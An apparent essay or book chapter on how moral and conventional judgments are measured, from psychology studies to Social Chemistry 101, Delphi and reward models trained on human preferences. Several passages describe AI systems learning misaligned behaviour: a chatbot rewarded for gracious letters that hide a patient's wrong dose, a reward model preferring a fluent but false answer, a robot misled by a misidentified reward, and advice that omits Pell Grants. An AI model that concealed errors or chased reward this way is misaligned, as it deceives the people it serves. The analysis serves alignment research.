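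In *On the Morality of Harm*, Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered that some rights are local. A fifteen-year-old had the right to a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and either country's parliament could change the law. So the critics must mean rights that hold everywhere and that no authority can remove. But someone who believes that whipping violates such a right can hardly say that an authority could make it acceptable, unless she is irrational. The critics are then claiming little more than that people are consistent. Stich and colleagues also pointed out that some participants changed their verdicts even when the critics repeated the survey. For the whipping story, 16% condemned the modern officer but accepted the historical one, compared with 41% in the original survey.

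Stich and colleagues are right that harm alone does not guarantee the moral pattern. Their opponents make a narrower claim, that people give moral answers about harm they consider unjust but not about harm they consider justified. This claim is useful even if it is close to a truism. Cruelty, the example that defines a moral judgment, is unjustified harm, so if the claim is true, the questions measure something close to what Turiel wanted them to measure.

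### Theft and rape in seven societies

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, chose acts that are much harder to justify, including theft, rape, unprovoked wife-beating and bribing a witness to have an innocent person punished. The 237 participants were adults from two indigenous South American societies, a Fijian, an Indonesian and a Melanesian society, a Ukrainian village, and Californian cities. They rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened in a distant society.

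In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval clearly softened judgments in four of the societies. Fessler's team argued that moral judgment evolved to help people manage their reputations and relationships in their own communities, so distant wrongs trouble them less. The effects were strongest in the Ukrainian village and weakest in Fiji, where distance had an effect but the authority's approval did not.

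Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same answers, looking only at cases where someone had first condemned an act. In 77% to 98% of those cases, depending on the society and the new situation, the person still condemned the act in the new situation. They added that some of the people who changed their minds may have assumed that the authority knew something they didn't, such as a reason why the man had hit his wife.

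In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied that they had predicted people would condemn distant acts less severely, not that they would accept them. If distance made no difference, as many judgments should become harsher as milder. But people whose judgments became milder outnumbered those whose judgments became harsher by more than nine to one for acts long ago and eleven to one for acts far away. The effect held in six of the seven societies even when they reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad".

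The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Turiel asked whether an act would still be wrong, and Piazza and Sousa's count is the relevant evidence for that. It favours the natural-kind defence, at least for gross injustices, because people still gave the moral answer in a large majority of cases. Fessler's result matters more for rating scales. Someone who rates a theft "extremely bad" in her own town and the same theft "bad" in another century has changed her score without treating the rule against theft as a convention.

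The Stanford Encyclopedia considers it very much an open question whether the natural-kind defence succeeds. The features seem to occur together consistently enough for the defence when people see an act as a plain injustice. They occur separately much more often when people disagree about whether a harm is justified, as with whipping and spanking. A researcher may therefore need to know how a person understands an act before interpreting the answers, although the test was supposed to reveal what kind of judgment the person was making. Researchers have also never asked the test's questions about many acts that people around the world take very seriously, such as apostasy, marrying a cousin or failing to circumcise one's sons.

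### The same mark from different raters

Haidt and colleagues first asked whether an act was perfectly OK, a little wrong or very wrong, which resembles an approval rating. The Philadelphia students called the offensive acts wrong in 40% of their answers and treated them as wrong everywhere in 14%. So at most 35% (14/40) of their disapproving answers were about acts they thought wrong everywhere. The lower-class Philadelphians called the acts wrong in 85% of their answers and treated them as wrong everywhere in 63%. Both must be true of at least 48% of their answers (85 + 63 − 100), or 56% of the disapproving ones. When a student and a lower-class Philadelphian both said it was "a little wrong" to clean a bathroom with a flag, the student was probably reporting a local standard, but the other may well have meant that it was wrong everywhere.

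Their answers probably had different sources too. In the groups that mostly tolerated the offensive acts, seeing harm in an act predicted judging it wrong everywhere better than expecting to be bothered by it did. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, expecting to be bothered was the better predictor. A reward model trained on pooled answers to the first question would receive the same label for all of these judgments, and the proportions of each kind would depend on whom the developer hired.

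Asking raters for a specifically moral verdict might not help, because words for "immoral" cover different acts in different languages. Emma Buchtel and colleagues reported in 2015 that Chinese speakers apply *bu daode*, the usual word for "immoral", more readily to uncivilized acts than to very harmful ones, whereas Westerners connect "immoral" closely with harm. This doesn't show that Chinese speakers think uncivilized acts are worse than very harmful ones, or that they can't tell the two apart. But a rater in Beijing might label spitting in the street "immoral" and a rater in Toronto might not, even if they agreed completely about how bad it was and whether a different custom would make it acceptable.

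## Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi: from separate labels to a single verdict

Raters can record more than a verdict if asked. In 2020, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Social Chemistry 101, a dataset in which paid workers had labelled everyday rules in a dozen ways, including whether each rule concerned morality or social norms. A year later, several of the same researchers used the dataset to train Delphi, a model that gave verdicts on acts people described to it. They trained it on the workers' verdicts but not on their labels for morality and social norms. Both projects are old by AI research standards, but few others make it so easy to follow the distinction between morality and social norms from the rater to the model.

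### How workers wrote and labelled the rules

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started with 104,000 one-line situations. About 60% were titles of posts from two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The rest came from a collection of very short stories and the advice column Dear Abby.

Workers read a situation, such as "not wanting to do household chores", and wrote between one and five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". The workers wrote 292,000 rules. They then labelled them on 12 attributes, and these five bear most on the difference between morality and convention:

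| Attribute | What the worker decided | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Category | What kind of rule it is | Morality or ethics, social norms, advice, "it is what it is" |
| Social judgment | How the rule judges the act | Five steps from very bad to very good |
| Expected agreement | How many people would agree | Five steps from almost no one to over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people they know, feel about the act | Five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
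| Legality | How legal the act is where the worker lives | Illegal, tolerated, legal |

The category label comes closest to Turiel's distinction. The instructions give "It's wrong to turn your back on your friends who need your help" as an example of morality, shaking hands with your opponent after losing as a social norm, taking the medicine your doctor prescribes as advice, and "It is nice to be tall" as a description of how things are. Workers could choose several categories or none, which makes sense because an act like pushing into a queue can fit more than one.

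But Forbes and colleagues designed the categories mainly to separate rules about conduct from tips and general knowledge, and they acknowledged the lines were not always clear. None of the 12 attributes records whether the act would be all right if the rule were different. A worker who called the handshake a social norm may have thought another sport could do without it, or only that handshakes matter less than friendship.

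It is also unclear how often two workers would have put the same rule in the same category, because Forbes and colleagues report no overall measure of agreement. They did ask 50 workers to label the same 400 rules, but used the answers to look for differences between groups. These were small. For example, women and city-dwellers expected slightly more people to agree with a judgment. Workers with similar backgrounds could still have disagreed a great deal. The pool was not very diverse either, since 89% of the 137 workers were white and nearly all had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

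Another way to check the labels is to test whether a model can learn them. Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write rules that matched specified labels, such as a rule about morality that called an act bad. Human judges then assessed whether the rules matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model, a version of GPT-2, scored 0.71 for category (such as morality or social norms) and 0.51 for social judgment (such as good or bad). Rules picked at random from the dataset scored 0.59 and 0.27, so the model's gain over random rules was twice as large for social judgment as for category. Category may have been harder for the model to learn or for the judges to recognize.

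### Judgment plotted against pressure

Because the workers had labelled judgment and pressure separately, Forbes and colleagues could plot one against the other. They scored the judgment from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) and multiplied it by expected agreement, scored from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (over 90%). A very bad act that nearly everyone condemns therefore scores −2 × 4 = −8, which puts it at the far left of the plot. The vertical axis shows cultural pressure, with strong pressure against the act at the bottom.

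Most of the rules lie roughly along a line. People feel pressure to do good things and not to do bad ones, and illegal acts cluster at the bottom left of the plot. But many rules lie off the line, so the pressure ratings add information to the ratings of how good or bad an act is. Workers reported no pressure about some acts they rated as good or bad, and strong pressure about some they rated as neutral. Forbes and colleagues interpreted this spread as illustrating the difference between morality and cultural pressure.

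The instructions' own examples count against treating the acts rated bad without pressure as moral wrongs and the neutral acts under pressure as breaches of convention. The example of strong pressure against an act is harming an animal on purpose, and the example of strong pressure for one is wearing clothes in public. Pressure can therefore be strong because an act is cruel or because it breaks a custom.

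The acts that the plot shows as neutral but under strong pressure may not be neutral. Workers had to label the judgment that a rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it, and could show disagreement only by giving the rule a low score for expected agreement. Suppose one worker writes "It's okay to kick a dog". A second worker has to label the judgment "expected or OK", which counts as 0, even if she expects almost no one to agree and feels strong pressure against kicking dogs. The plot then shows a cruel act as a neutral one under strong pressure. A second plot, which doesn't multiply the numbers, is consistent with this explanation, since the neutral acts under strong pressure appear there among the rules that workers expected few people to accept.

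Multiplying the labels also gives different judgments the same score. An act that is "bad" by nearly universal agreement scores −1 × 4 = −4, and so does a "very bad" act on which people are evenly split (−2 × 2). Any judgment that almost no one shares scores 0, however severe it is. Forbes and colleagues warn in a footnote that the labels are ordered categories, so plotting them as numbers is an abuse of notation, and multiplying two of them is worse. They offer the plots as illustrations and make no quantitative claims from them. The plots show that workers gave different answers about judgment and pressure, but not how many of the rules are conventions.

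### What reached Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples from five datasets. About 87% came from Social Chemistry 101, often with the same rule reworded several ways. The other datasets contained short scenarios with an obviously right or wrong act, stories with a moral and an immoral version, social media posts rated for offensiveness, and pairs of acts in which a worker had picked the less ethical one. Delphi learned mostly from verdicts on single acts, so this was not preference learning in the usual sense, but its developers faced a similar choice about how much of each rater's judgment to pass on to the model.

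A user typed in an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi produced a class and a short phrase, in this case "It's bad". The class was good, bad or discretionary, where "discretionary" meant that the choice was up to the individual. Delphi had no class for acts that are wrong only because of a rule that could be changed.

Jiang and colleagues took the class in Delphi's answers from the workers' social judgment label and the phrase from the judgment in the worker's own words. The label's definition of "bad" covers acts that are "frowned upon, rude, unkind", so running a blender at 5am and abandoning a friend in need would normally both fall in the bad class. From the workers' wording, Delphi learned to answer "it's rude" about the blender and "it's wrong" about the friend. Neither part of the answer included the category or cultural pressure labels.

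The phrase preserved some of the difference between moral and conventional judgments, but only as much as the workers' wording did. One rule in Social Chemistry 101 is that it's rude to exclude others from a get-together. Leaving someone out can also be cruel, and the model can't learn from the word "rude" whether the worker thought it was.

The phrases for three of the other datasets gave Delphi even less information. Jiang and colleagues took them from prepared lists or derived them from the class, so the wording added nothing about why a rater had objected. They also used partly automatic methods to reverse the workers' rules, creating false statements for Delphi to reject. For example, "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which treats "rude" as the opposite of "kind".

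Delphi used moral and conventional terms loosely. It called mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour "rude" and driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car "bad", although both involve theft and neither is mainly a matter of manners.

Delphi's scores don't show whether it used "it's rude" and "it's wrong" for different kinds of wrong. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative, then counted Delphi's phrase as correct if it fell on the same side as the worker's. "It's rude" and "it's wrong" should therefore score the same, since both express disapproval. Human evaluators also judged whether 1,000 of Delphi's phrases about described acts were plausible, and accepted 91%. That test was more sensitive to word choice, but an evaluator might well accept "it's rude" for the stolen mower.

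*TrustGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for eight language models including an early ChatGPT, went further and merged the phrases themselves. It sorted the most common judgments in Social Chemistry 101 into "it's good", "it's okay" and "it's bad", with "it's rude", "it's wrong" and "you shouldn't" all under "it's bad".

In one test, a model read a description of an act and had to choose between "it's okay", "it's good" and "it's wrong". A model that reserved "wrong" for moral wrongs and answered "it's okay" about the blender, because no other option fit better, would lose a mark under the strict scoring. Huang and colleagues also used a more lenient score, because people differ in how they judge such acts. That score accepts "it's okay" about the blender, but it also accepts "it's okay" about an act of cruelty, so neither score rewards a model for treating cruelty and bad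 manners differently.

### Ketchup on a salad

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi through its public website on 16 short descriptions that psychologists had written as breaches of social convention. In one, a man puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. The psychologists' 330 participants thought such behaviour strange but hardly wrong, rating its wrongness at an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi judged 11 of the 16 acts wrong, including the ketchup, and none discretionary.

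Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi could not distinguish morality from personal taste. Their result shows that Delphi condemned harmless oddities that people tolerate, even though the discretionary class was available. It is weaker evidence that Delphi could not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The children in Turiel's studies also called chewing gum in class wrong, and they revealed that they saw the rule as a convention only when the interviewer asked whether chewing gum would be wrong if it were permitted or done somewhere else. Fraser and colleagues did not ask Delphi whether the ketchup would be all right in a restaurant where everyone did it.

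A few of Delphi's other answers come closer to showing whether its judgments change with place. Jiang and colleagues report that it labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, as a model that had learned conventions should. It also made mistakes, such as labeling it "normal" to eat with the left hand in India, where people consider this unclean.

Its answers about cruelty were more worrying. Delphi called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but said that torturing a cat "if others don't see it" was "okay". Being seen can matter a great deal to whether an act is bad manners, but it doesn't change how much the cat suffers. However, small changes in wording often changed Delphi's verdicts for no good reason. For example, it accepted practising the drums at 12:15pm but called it rude at 12:30pm. The answers about the cat therefore don't show that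 Delphi treated cruelty as bad manners.

Asking Delphi directly about custom was no more reliable. Fraser and colleagues found that it disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, and also with the statement that such an action may be wrong. These answers are contradictory, so they don't show whether Delphi treated right and wrong as independent of tradition.

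Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi the five harmless taboo stories from Haidt's interviews, including the one about the family who eat their dog, and it condemned all five. They had expected it to tolerate them because its answers on standard questionnaires had resembled those of young, liberal, highly educated Americans, who tend to care more about personal freedom than about community or religion. Many of the adults Haidt interviewed also condemned the stories, so Delphi's verdicts aren't errors in themselves, but they don't match its questionnaire answers.

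The taboo stories and the ketchup may have the same explanation. Many of the situations in Social Chemistry 101 came from confessions and quarrels, in which somebody already suspected that something was wrong. A model trained on them could learn that an unusual act is probably bad. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, even labeling each rule carefully would not have been enough, because the training data would also have needed many unusual acts that nobody minds.

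### Averages, oxen and majorities

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, had already objected that Delphi's data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, apparently because of a Mormon religious rule. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the person wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require. Talat and colleagues considered only the last a possible ethical question.

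Forbes and colleagues had suggested that later users of Social Chemistry 101 might filter the rules by category label, which could have removed much of the advice. Jiang and colleagues mentioned no such filter in their account of Delphi's training data. They did say that the data covered social norms as well as morality, so the mixture was deliberate. But users could not reliably tell from Delphi's answers whether they were getting a moral judgment or a social norm.

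Talat and colleagues also objected to learning morality by averaging people's judgments. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average guess of an ox's weight at a contest was very close to the true weight. But an ox has one weight, which anyone can check with a scale. Many Europeans, in some areas a majority, hold prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on their judgments might reproduce those views. Talat and colleagues argued that widespread prejudice does not make discrimination right. They added that a model that labels actions as wrong sets a standard, even if its developers only meant to describe opinion.

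In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that describing moral opinions is different from endorsing them. Researchers at the World Values Survey have reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without claiming that the majority is right. Jiang and colleagues said that treating Delphi's answers as correct would require a further argument, which they did not make, and they warned people not to use Delphi for advice. They took no side on averaging. If there are moral truths, combining many judgments might get closer to them, as it does when people guess the number of marbles in a jar. If there are none, the judgments still record what people think.

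Jiang and colleagues also rejected the charge that a model can't learn anything consistent from conflicting judgments. Moral philosophers often start with intuitions that contradict one another, then revise both the intuitions and their general principles until they fit together, a process John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. But they admitted that Delphi did not resolve conflicts this way, so their argument defends the use of conflicting data more than it defends Delphi.

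The comparison with a survey is fair for the dataset but less so for the model. A survey gives the share of people in a certain country who disapprove of something, whereas Delphi returned only a verdict such as "It's wrong".

Averaging raters' judgments is a reasonable way to learn conventions but a risky way to learn morality, because a majority of local raters is a better guide to whether a kiss on the cheek is polite than to whether discriminating against Roma is wrong. Both sides also discuss averaging as if it worked equally well, or equally badly, for every kind of judgment. Developers who want to use averaging only for conventions need to know which judgments are conventional and which are moral.

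### What followed

Jiang and colleagues later trained an improved version, Delphi+, on a further 78,131 questions that the public had typed into the website, many of them about gender, race and other identities. At least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each question, and the researchers kept conflicting answers instead of taking a vote. Delphi+ wrongly denied that a particular group had some human right in 0.68% of cases, down from 1.3% for Delphi. Keeping the disagreements preserved more information about who disapproved of an act, but not about why. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a journal version of the work, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Language models have since become far more capable than Delphi, so its mistakes about salads and cats are not evidence about current models.

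Other researchers used Delphi as part of larger systems, for example to steer game-playing agents towards socially acceptable behaviour. Jiang and colleagues used it to guide story writing. A language model wrote five possible next sentences, and Delphi gave each version of the story a positive, a neutral and a negative score. The program subtracted the negative score from the positive one and normally kept the version with the highest result. Human readers rated these stories as showing more care and fairness than stories written without Delphi.

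This use of Delphi did not need the phrase. If a sentence about a man chewing with his mouth open scored 0.1 for positive and 0.8 for negative, its result would be −0.7, and a sentence about him kicking a dog could get the same result.

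## Pairwise comparisons: what a reward model can recover from approval

Delphi learned from verdicts in the workers' own words, so it could at least learn the difference between "rude" and "wrong". Developers who train a chatbot by preference learning usually keep only the rater's choice between two answers. How much a reward model can learn about morality from these choices depends on which answers the raters compared and how often the morally better answer differed from the more polite one.

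### What Anthropic asked its raters

The AI company Anthropic published a well-known dataset of this kind. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid workers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the developers then treated as the worse one. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

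Bai and colleagues did not try to define helpfulness or harm, mostly letting workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". Their examples of harm included help with planning a bank robbery and toxic language. One idea they sent workers for tricking the model was to give it a list of curse words and ask what comes next. Robbing a bank is morally wrong, while swearing mostly breaks a convention about language, but workers recorded either one with the same click. The helpfulness instructions also mixed moral and conventional standards, telling workers never to reward false claims and that the AI should always be polite and friendly.

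Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a worker's horror at the robbery counted no more than her moderate dislike of the swearing. They chose their regular workers for the quality of their conversations, not for agreement about what was harmful. When the researchers later made some of the same choices, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

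Practice has changed since then. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used human ratings for helpfulness but replaced human ratings of harm with an AI model's. The company now trains its Claude models towards *Claude's Constitution* (lead authors Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values it wants them to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses this document to rank possible responses for training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* still lists human annotation among the company's sources of data. Other developers use different methods, and Coyne finds that they often explain only partly or not at all how they choose raters, what instructions they give them and how they combine the answers.

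A written standard still leaves raters some discretion. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which annotators often disagreed about which response was more helpful, harmless and honest.

### Two letters about a wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacist has given a patient the wrong dose of a drug and asks a chatbot to write to her. Each letter the chatbot might write has some moral merit, m, and some degree of fit with convention, c, which covers things like courtesy and tone. Neither number appears in the training data. The raters care about both, and their approval of a letter, u, is

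u = m + 1.5c

Now suppose m and c are equal for every answer in the training data. The honest, considerate answers are also the polite ones, and the answers that would hurt somebody are rude to the same degree. An answer with m = 2 then also has c = 2, and the raters' approval of it is 2 + 3 = 5, which equals both 2.5m and 2.5c. A reward model that scores only morality, as 2.5m, would therefore give each answer in the data the same score as one that scores only manners, as 2.5c, or one that copies the raters exactly. All three would predict the raters' choices equally well, however many choices the developers collected.

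The three rewards give different scores when the chatbot writes its letters. One letter is gracious. It thanks the patient for her trust, wishes her well and mentions that the pharmacy has "updated" her prescription, without saying that she has been taking the wrong dose. Its moral merit is −2 and its fit with convention is 3. The other letter is blunt. It has no greeting, says that the pharmacist got the dose wrong and tells her to ring her doctor today. Its moral merit is 2 and its fit with convention is −1.

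| Reward | Gracious letter | Blunt letter | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5m | −5 | 5 | Blunt |
| 2.5c | 7.5 | −2.5 | Gracious |
| m + 1.5c | 2.5 | 0.5 | Gracious |

Under m + 1.5c, the gracious letter scores 2 points higher, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a rater picks it.

These are only three of the rewards that fit the data. Any reward of the form am + bc fits equally well if a + b = 2.5. Under such a reward, the gracious letter leads by 4(b − a), so the blunt letter wins whenever a is larger than b. The choice between the letters therefore depends on the difference between a and b, but the training data determine only their sum.

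In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use the framework of causal inference to argue that a developer can learn how each of two features of an answer affects people's choices only from data in which the features occur in every combination. If the features are perfectly correlated, nobody can separate their effects.

Real data are rarely that bad, and what a reward model learned in its earlier training as a language model about admitting medical mistakes might make it lean towards 2.5m. But that would be luck, since the ratings support 2.5c just as well.

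### When more comparisons help

Developers can fix this by showing raters some pairs in which the decent answer is the ill-mannered one. A single pair can be enough in this simple case. If many raters see the two letters and 88% pick the gracious one, its lead must be 2 points, so 4(b − a) = 2 and b is 0.5 larger than a. Since a and b add up to 2.5, a is 1 and b is 1.5. This rules out the other two rewards in the table, because each gives one letter a lead of 10 points and so predicts that practically every rater will pick it.

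Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much it matters if such pairs are scarce. They took a dataset of answers already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and replaced raters with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of answers that differed in how closely the two scores were correlated. The training data included the text and the choices but not the scores.

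When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model predicted 64.5% of choices correctly on new examples where they tended to conflict. Accuracy fell to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9 and to 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. If honesty and courtesy are correlated about that strongly in chatbot answers, a reward model could do only a little better than chance on letters like the pharmacist's.

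A developer might not notice this, because accuracy on new examples that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Developers commonly check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, which tests it mainly on cases where the competing rewards agree.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show that a robot can perform badly even when the reward model used to train it passes the check. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, again computing the choices from a known goal. The reward models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-back choices. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the reward model could not distinguish "close to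 the mouth" from "further in this direction". A robot trained on its scores sometimes moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true goal, yet the reward model scored it more than twice as high.

The second stage of training causes much of this problem, because it optimizes for the highest score and so moves the chatbot away from the examples the raters saw. A chatbot trained on 2.5c would be rewarded for writing more and more gracious letters, but not for mentioning the dose. Gracious letters that leave out the dose might therefore become common in its output after training, even if they were rare in the comparisons.

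This failure is serious but could in principle be fixed. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting data with better coverage and asking for new comparisons during training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to vary the features of answers deliberately instead of relying on whatever users happen to ask. For the pharmacist, that would mean writing polite and rude versions of both the honest letter and the evasive one.

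### When the raters themselves prefer the gracious letter

In the example, though, the better data showed that a is 1 and b is 1.5. The reward model has now learned the raters' approval perfectly, and it scores the gracious letter higher because the raters prefer it. If the developers collect another million comparisons of the same kind, they will estimate the 88% figure more precisely, but the reward model will still score the gracious letter above the honest one.

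The developers can't delete the 1.5c from the finished formula and keep the m, because they haven't measured m and c separately. They can infer only u from the choices, and different values of m and c can give the same u. In the example, the raters think that concealing the error is clearly wrong (m = −2) and love the tone (c = 3), so u = −2 + 4.5 = 2.5. Other raters might think the letter is rather kind, because it spares the patient a fright (m = 1), and find the tone merely pleasant (c = 1), so u = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The two groups would make exactly the same choices even though they disagree about whether the letter is wrong.

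If we add any amount to an answer's moral merit and subtract two thirds of that amount from its fit with convention, its approval stays the same. We can do this for every possible answer at once, so even complete knowledge of which answers people prefer would leave their moral judgments open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more extreme result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) about learning what people want from what they do. Even a rule that favours simpler explanations can't always exclude absurd ones that fit all the behaviour, such as that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. We need something besides the choices to identify people's moral judgments, and one candidate is a question to the raters about moral merit alone.

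How much harm this does depends on the weights. If the raters cared more about morality, with u = 1.5m + c, the gracious letter would score 0 and the blunt one 2, so the blunt letter would win with probability 0.88. I chose the other weights to make the problem visible, and nobody knows the real ones. But if convention has any positive weight, a good enough fit with it can outweigh a moral fault. Under 1.5m + c, a letter that hides the error would still beat the blunt one if its fit with convention were above 5.

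Bai and colleagues report a real case that resembles the two letters, though it involves honesty and polish rather than morality and manners. A person asks how a US presidential election works. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other is fluent but contains mistakes, including the claim that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the correct number is 270). The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher.

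Either failure could explain this. Bai and colleagues suggest a shortage of suitable data, since people had written the two replies and the reward model had trained only on AI-written ones. But they also say they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. If the workers would have picked the fluent reply, the reward model predicted their approval correctly, and training it on more of their choices would have made that prediction more confident.

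*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) reports a clearer case of raters approving of the wrong thing, at least by the researchers' standard. The experimenters wanted a simulated self-driving car to choose whichever action had the best outcome. Human raters instead rewarded actions that looked heroic, which taught the car a coherent goal that the experimenters had not intended. The car reached 90.3% accuracy when it learned from a reward built into the simulation, but stayed near 50% with the raters' feedback. It's hard to say how much of the gap was due to the raters' preference for heroic actions, because the reward model also overfitted to noise in the ratings and the car developed a tendency to swerve left. The raters also may not have been mistaken, since they were disagreeing with a utilitarian theory that many moral philosophers disagree with too.

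### Raters who weigh manners and morality differently

In the example so far, all raters share one formula. But the 88% could also come from a divided group, in which 88 raters in 100 always pick the gracious letter and the other 12 never do. Since the data don't usually record who made each choice, a reward model can't distinguish these situations.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data the reward model receives. The rater's identity is one example. Another is how she understood the instructions, which matters a lot if developers let raters use their own idea of harm.

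Standard preference learning provably handles hidden context according to an old voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. When there are only two answers, this is a majority vote.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters judge the letters by m + 1.5c, as before, and prefer the gracious one by 2 points. The other 40 care much more about honesty and judge by 3m + 0.5c. They score the gracious letter −4.5 and the blunt one 5.5, a difference of 10 points. If each rater picks the letter they prefer, the gracious one gets 60% of the choices, and the reward model gives it a lead of about 0.4 points. But average approval across all 100 raters is higher for the blunt letter, at 2.5 compared with −0.3 for the gracious one. The reward model misses this because a strong preference counts the same as a mild one when each rater only picks a letter.

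Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves the majority a little reading but greatly harms the minority.

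Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average approval from choices alone, even from an unlimited number of them. They don't claim that the average is always the better guide, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. That caution applies to the letters too, because a strong preference need not be a moral one. If 40 raters were outraged by the missing greeting, they would pull the average just as far in the other direction. Averaging also assumes that one person's 10 points mean the same as another's, which choices can't establish.

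Their proposed method at least makes some of the disagreement visible. The reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and the range is wide when the choices suggest that people judged the answer by different standards. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset without labels showing which workers had judged helpfulness and which had judged harm. Depending on the version of the method, the text of the answers could account for 0.89 or 0.63 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, and 0.53 or 0.41 for the combined data. The drop suggests that the combined judgments depended on something missing from the text.

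The new method also helped with a set of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A version of the new method could judge each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer some raters would hate got a low score. Judging this way, it scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the prompts.

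This would help with the divided group of raters. The gracious letter would get a wide range, and a cautious developer could avoid it or look at it more closely. But the range shows only that raters disagree, not whether they disagree about honesty, greetings or what the instructions meant. And if all the raters judge by m + 1.5c, they don't disagree at all, so a method that looks for differences between raters won't detect that each of them is mixing morality with manners.

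Recording which standard each rater applied can still fail to separate the standards if raters applying different ones see different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on a version of Anthropic's data in which every choice was labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness. When the helpfulness choices were all about ordinary requests and the harmlessness choices were all about attempts to provoke harm, the reward models could not transfer either standard to the other kind of prompt, where their accuracy was below 55%. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts. Developers who wanted separate moral and conventional ratings would therefore have to collect both for the same answers. If they asked about morality only for robberies and about manners only for dinner parties, the reward model could learn to recognise the topic instead of the kind of wrong.

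All of this assumes that a rater has a settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make one up on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This may overstate the noise, because consistent annotators may also hold different views from inconsistent ones. Still, it suggests that for nearly one prompt in five, the label a reward model learns from depends on which annotators the developers keep.

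### How reward models do on moral tests

Reward models might have learned a good deal about morality in practice, whatever the theory allows. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and examined five highly rated reward models in detail in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They turned each example from existing collections of moral examples into a pair of texts and counted how often the reward model scored the better text higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

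One collection is Moral Stories, which Forbes and Hwang helped create after working on Social Chemistry 101. Each story has a situation and two endings, one in which the character follows a norm and one in which he breaks it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez left out the sentence that states the norm, so the reward models had to have learned it already. The other collection, ETHICS, has five parts based on different ideas in moral philosophy.

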